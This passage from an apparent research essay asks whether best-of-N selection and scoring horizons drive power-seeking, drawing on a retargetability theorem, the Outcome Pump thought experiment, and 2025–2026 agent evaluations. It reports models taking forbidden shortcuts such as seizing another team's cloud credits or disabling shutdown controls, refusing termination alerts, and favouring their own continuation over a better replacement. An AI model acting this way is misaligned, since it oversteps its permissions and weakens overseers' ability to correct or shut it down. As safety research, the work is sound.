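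This is consistent with the ratio cap, which lets best-of-2 raise the probability of the ordinary outcomes from 10% to at most 20%. Selection didn't create the preference for power, because a single random draw already ends with administrator rights 90% of the time. Averaged over all goals, that probability stays at 90% for any number of draws, since every outcome is equally likely to rank first.

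This result depends mostly on the base distribution being uniform. A cautious base model might instead give the 90 outcomes with administrator rights a total probability of 0.1%, spread evenly, and divide the rest evenly among the ordinary outcomes. The table shows how often best-of-k ends with administrator rights under that model.

| Draws (k) | Uniform base, average over goals | Cautious base, average over goals | Cautious base, goal that most favours power |
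|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 90% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 8% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 90% | 90% | 100% |

With the cautious base, best-of-16 ends without administrator rights at least 98% of the time, whatever the goal. The theorem doesn't apply here because the draws aren't uniform. But as the number of draws k grows, the base distribution matters less, and after a million draws the number of outcomes again determines the result. So for a model that rarely seeks power, the theorem is a poor objection to light selection but a better one to heavy selection.

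In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli distinguish choosing a final outcome at random from acting at random, much as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. This distinction helps explain why the uniform assumption is so strong. A uniform draw over outcomes assumes a chooser that can already reach all of them, including those that require gaining power first. A language model writing a patch samples text from a distribution, and most of that text doesn't lead to administrator rights.

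Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, another video game, also supports the short-horizon explanation. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die after any of them except climbing down a ladder. If rewards depend only on the first move, then of all the ways to assign five different rewards to the moves, only one in five makes climbing down best, so most goals lead to death. If rewards depend on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, the same kind of counting shows that most goals favour climbing down, because far more screens are possible for a player who survives and leaves the first room. They acknowledge that choosers retargetable only over actions seem less concerning, though also less useful.

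### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a thought experiment that isolates selection even further, because it involves no agent and no plan. The Outcome Pump is a time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It can also score outcomes and make a reset less likely when the score is higher. Someone uses it to get their mother out of a burning building, and sets the score to her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far into the air, which increases that distance.

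Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters carry the mother to safety in 10% of possible futures, she falls to her death from a window in 1%, and the gas main explodes in one in a million. In the rest, she stays inside. The explosion would move her furthest, followed by the rescue and then the fall. A pump limited to 4 bits could sample 16 futures and keep the one in which she ends up furthest away.

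| Futures sampled | Explosion | Rescue | Fatal fall | Stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pump) | 0.0001% | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 16 (4 bits) | 0.0016% | 81.5% | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| 1 million (20 bits) | 63% | 37% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 4-bit pump is a fairly good rescue device, but the unlimited one always kills the woman it is meant to save. Both use the same score over the same few minutes, so the difference comes entirely from the strength of selection. Yudkowsky's own pump is also limited, because it breaks down before a sufficiently unlikely outcome occurs. If it breaks down in one future in a trillion, it can't produce outcomes much rarer than that, which limits it to around 40 bits of selection.

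The pump also has a Regret Button, and almost certainly resets any future in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. The result resembles an AI disabling its overseer, although no part of the machine wanted the user dead. Selection discarded the futures in which the user pressed the button, which left one in which they couldn't. If the user would press it after 99% of explosions, an explosion without a press has a probability of one in 100 million. An unlimited pump would still find that outcome, while the 4-bit pump would return it at most 16 times in 100 million.

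None of this is power-seeking in the usual sense, because the score covers only a few minutes and nobody gains lasting control. If the user instead set the score to their own wealth in ten years, an unlimited pump would favour futures in which the user held a monopoly or had captured a government. The people in those futures would do all the planning. The 4-bit pump would also favour those futures, but could make them at most 16 times as likely. Power raises the score here because the horizon is long, but the limit on selection keeps such futures rare if they were rare to begin with.

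### What researchers have measured in language models

No study appears to have varied N, or a selector's horizon, while measuring power-seeking in language models. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by He and colleagues, examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as resources or survival, that help with many other goals. It compares training methods and does not test the effect of selecting among a model's outputs. Recent studies do provide base rates of power-seeking and some evidence about what raises them.

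*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. The rate depended heavily on the conditions, with 210 runs in each.

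| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with task success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the models took resources or control because it helped with the task. The blocked route is more relevant to best-of-N, because a scorer that rewards completed tasks would favour runs that used the shortcut. If the scorer always ranked those runs highest, best-of-4 could raise the rate of shortcut use from 17.6% to at most 54%, and to less if the shortcuts were concentrated in a few tasks, as they were in the experiment overall.

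A short horizon might not have prevented many of these shortcuts. Moving credits from another team fixes a budget shortfall immediately, so even a scorer with a one-step horizon could favour it. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In the task with the most clearly delayed benefit, a model could hide notes for its own future sessions. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. The tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of horizon, but these results suggest that taking resources is often a one-step shortcut.

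*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux machine, giving each model ten tasks in a row with up to 25 turns per task. It counted actions that gained resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. After corrections based on human review, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion about which task it was on. Threatening to terminate models that failed too many tests did not raise the average rate.

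Power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This is weak evidence about the effect of horizon, because more turns give a model more opportunities to seek power. If the short tasks averaged three turns, the same chance per turn would produce a rate of about 6% over 18 turns. Longer tasks were probably also harder. Azarm and colleagues warn that their tasks may be too short for power-seeking to emerge, and suggest testing models over days or weeks.

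The low rates also depend on what counts as power-seeking. When Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its task, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. The researchers classified these refusals separately as resistance to goal modification, although their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. The separation has some justification, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user message and the models often said they suspected a trick.

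A bias towards self-preservation can appear without a long task and before any selection. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether a better-performing system should replace the one in use. When a model played the system in use, it tended to favour itself if the improvement was small, but less so as the improvement grew. When it played the candidate, it usually favoured replacement for any improvement.

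A first test of selection could use existing data. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every combination of model, task and condition three times and published the records. Someone could keep the run with the best task score from each set of three and compare how often those runs took shortcuts with the rate for single runs. That would test only 1.6 bits of selection. Testing the horizon would require new runs, in which one scorer rated each command as the agent proposed it and another rated only the finished task.
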